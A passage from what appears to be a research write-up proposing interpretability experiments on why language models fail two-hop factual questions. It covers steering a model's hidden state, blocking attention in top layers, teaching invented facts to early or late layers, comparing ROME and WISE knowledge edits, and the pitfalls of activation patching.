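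Instead of excluding Lennon, researchers could lower his score to the level he usually has in successful runs. If $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score his name, $z_2$ is his score and $\bar{z}_2$ is that usual level, the change to the final state is

$$h' = h - \frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u$$

This correction ignores the rescaling before the final matrix. It also lowers Ono's score if her vector points partly in the same direction, which is likely for two people who often appear together in texts. To allow for this, researchers should measure how the same correction changes her score on unrelated questions.

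Researchers can't learn how the competition arose by changing the final state. They would have to reduce the support for Lennon earlier and let the remaining layers respond. In the question about Mozart's mother's spouse, the word "mother" is a good place to start, because Yu and colleagues found that the high layers at that word mattered more when the model answered with the bridge entity. Researchers could block attention from the end of the question to "mother" in only the top few layers, then extend the block to lower layers.

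Blocking too many layers will also remove the information about Maria that the model needs to find her husband. The competition explanation therefore predicts that Leopold will rank first when only the top layers are blocked, but not when the block covers more layers. If the model lacks the second fact, Leopold should have no particular advantage however many layers are blocked.

When the right answer wins in this test, something in the model must support it. Unless that support came from a shortcut, this would be strong evidence that the model wasn't missing a fact it needed for that question.

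### Teaching the fact to one part of the network

Researchers could also create the condition the hypothesis describes. They would invent a fact about a familiar person, such as John Lennon's favourite board game, and teach it to two copies of the same model.

In one copy of the model, the experimenters train only layers 1 to 12, on ordinary sentences that name Lennon. In the other, they train only layers 21 to 32, feeding layer 21 the model's internal states at the word "is" in two-hop questions. By that word, the model has inferred Lennon and read the relation "favourite board game", so the late layers learn the fact from the same kind of input they would receive when answering such a question.

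The researchers then ask both copies to name the favourite board game of the performer of *Imagine*. If late layers fail only because they lack facts, the copy with late training should succeed, and the one with early training should usually fail, even though it can answer the single-hop question. The researchers should use descriptions of Lennon that weren't used to produce the training states, so that the late layers can't succeed just by recognizing a state from training.

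Researchers should also teach half of the invented facts only to the early layers. As with the small transformers, correct answers to two-step questions about those facts would mean that the late training did more than add missing facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* ran part of this experiment on a small transformer. It trained layers 6 to 8 on pairs of hidden states, alternating with ordinary training so that the model would keep its existing abilities. The extra stage took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. But this stage began only after the model had learned to represent each entity consistently, and a pretrained model may not do that for every bridge entity.

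In pretrained models, the closest comparison comes from knowledge editing. Yao and colleagues compared ROME, which they applied to layer 5, with WISE, which edits later layers. The table gives each method's scores when the edited fact was the first hop and when it was the second.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, first hop | Llama 3 8B, second hop | Qwen2.5 7B, first hop | Qwen2.5 7B, second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
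| ROME (early layer) | 16.7% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE (later layers) | 49.9% | 67.4% | 8.3% | 33.6% |

Late edits did much better than early ones on second-hop facts in both models, as the hypothesis predicts. In Qwen, late edits had no advantage on first-hop facts, which fits the hypothesis especially well. But in Llama, WISE was also far better on first-hop facts, so which hop needs late layers can't fully explain the difference.

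The two methods also work differently. WISE switches to a separate set of edited weights when it detects a relevant input, so it may produce the new answer without a proper second hop. On MQuAKE-CF, a larger test of edited facts, the two methods scored much closer together in Llama, with 24% for WISE and 18% for ROME. A fair test would use the same training method in both parts of the network.

A clear result with invented facts would show that a missing fact in the late layers is enough to cause failures, but the model could still fail the question about Lennon and Ono for another reason.

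### What can go wrong

All these experiments except the last change hidden states directly, and a changed state may be unlike any that the model normally produces. For example, adding a representation of Lennon to a state that already represents Jackson could produce a mixture of the two. The model might then fail because its late layers can't read the mixture, even though they have the fact.

Researchers can check whether a patched state is unusual by comparing its length and direction with those of ordinary states at the same layer. They can also try the patch on questions the model answers correctly. If replacing one representation of Lennon with another makes the model get such a question wrong, the method isn't reliable enough to diagnose failures.

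Patching can also produce a right answer through a pathway that is normally inactive, a problem that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose direction $u$ in a hidden state identifies the performer, but no later layer reads it. Direction $w$ can change the answer, but it is always zero in ordinary runs. A researcher who doesn't know this patches along a mixture of the two, $v = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. If the states from two runs differ by $\Delta$ along $u$, and $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the patch changes the state by

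$$(\Delta u \cdot v)\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(u+w)$$

The patch has activated $w$, so the answer may change. That would make it look as if the model uses $v$ to identify the performer, even though it never does. This risk is greatest in experiments that change a single direction, such as strengthening the one for Lennon. Researchers should also remove that direction from runs where the model answers correctly. If the model uses the direction, it should then get some of those answers wrong.

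The choice of failures also affects the results, because a sample full of near misses will make every repair look effective. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question in several wordings and keeping only the questions the model consistently gets wrong. Lepori and colleagues chose sets on which their models scored close to 50%, which leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall. The same repairs might help less on questions that a model almost always gets wrong.

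Models can fail different questions for different reasons, and averages can hide this. In the Llama failures that Yao and colleagues studied, for example, early and late arrivals offset each other. Researchers should run all the experiments on the same questions and publish the results for each question.

The model's failure on a single question can also have more than one cause. The signal for Lennon might arrive both too late and too weak, so that neither an earlier arrival nor a stronger signal would fix the answer alone. Researchers would find this only by trying both repairs together. In other cases, either strengthening the signal for Lennon or suppressing Lennon as an answer might be enough to make Ono the top answer, so neither repair would identify the original cause.
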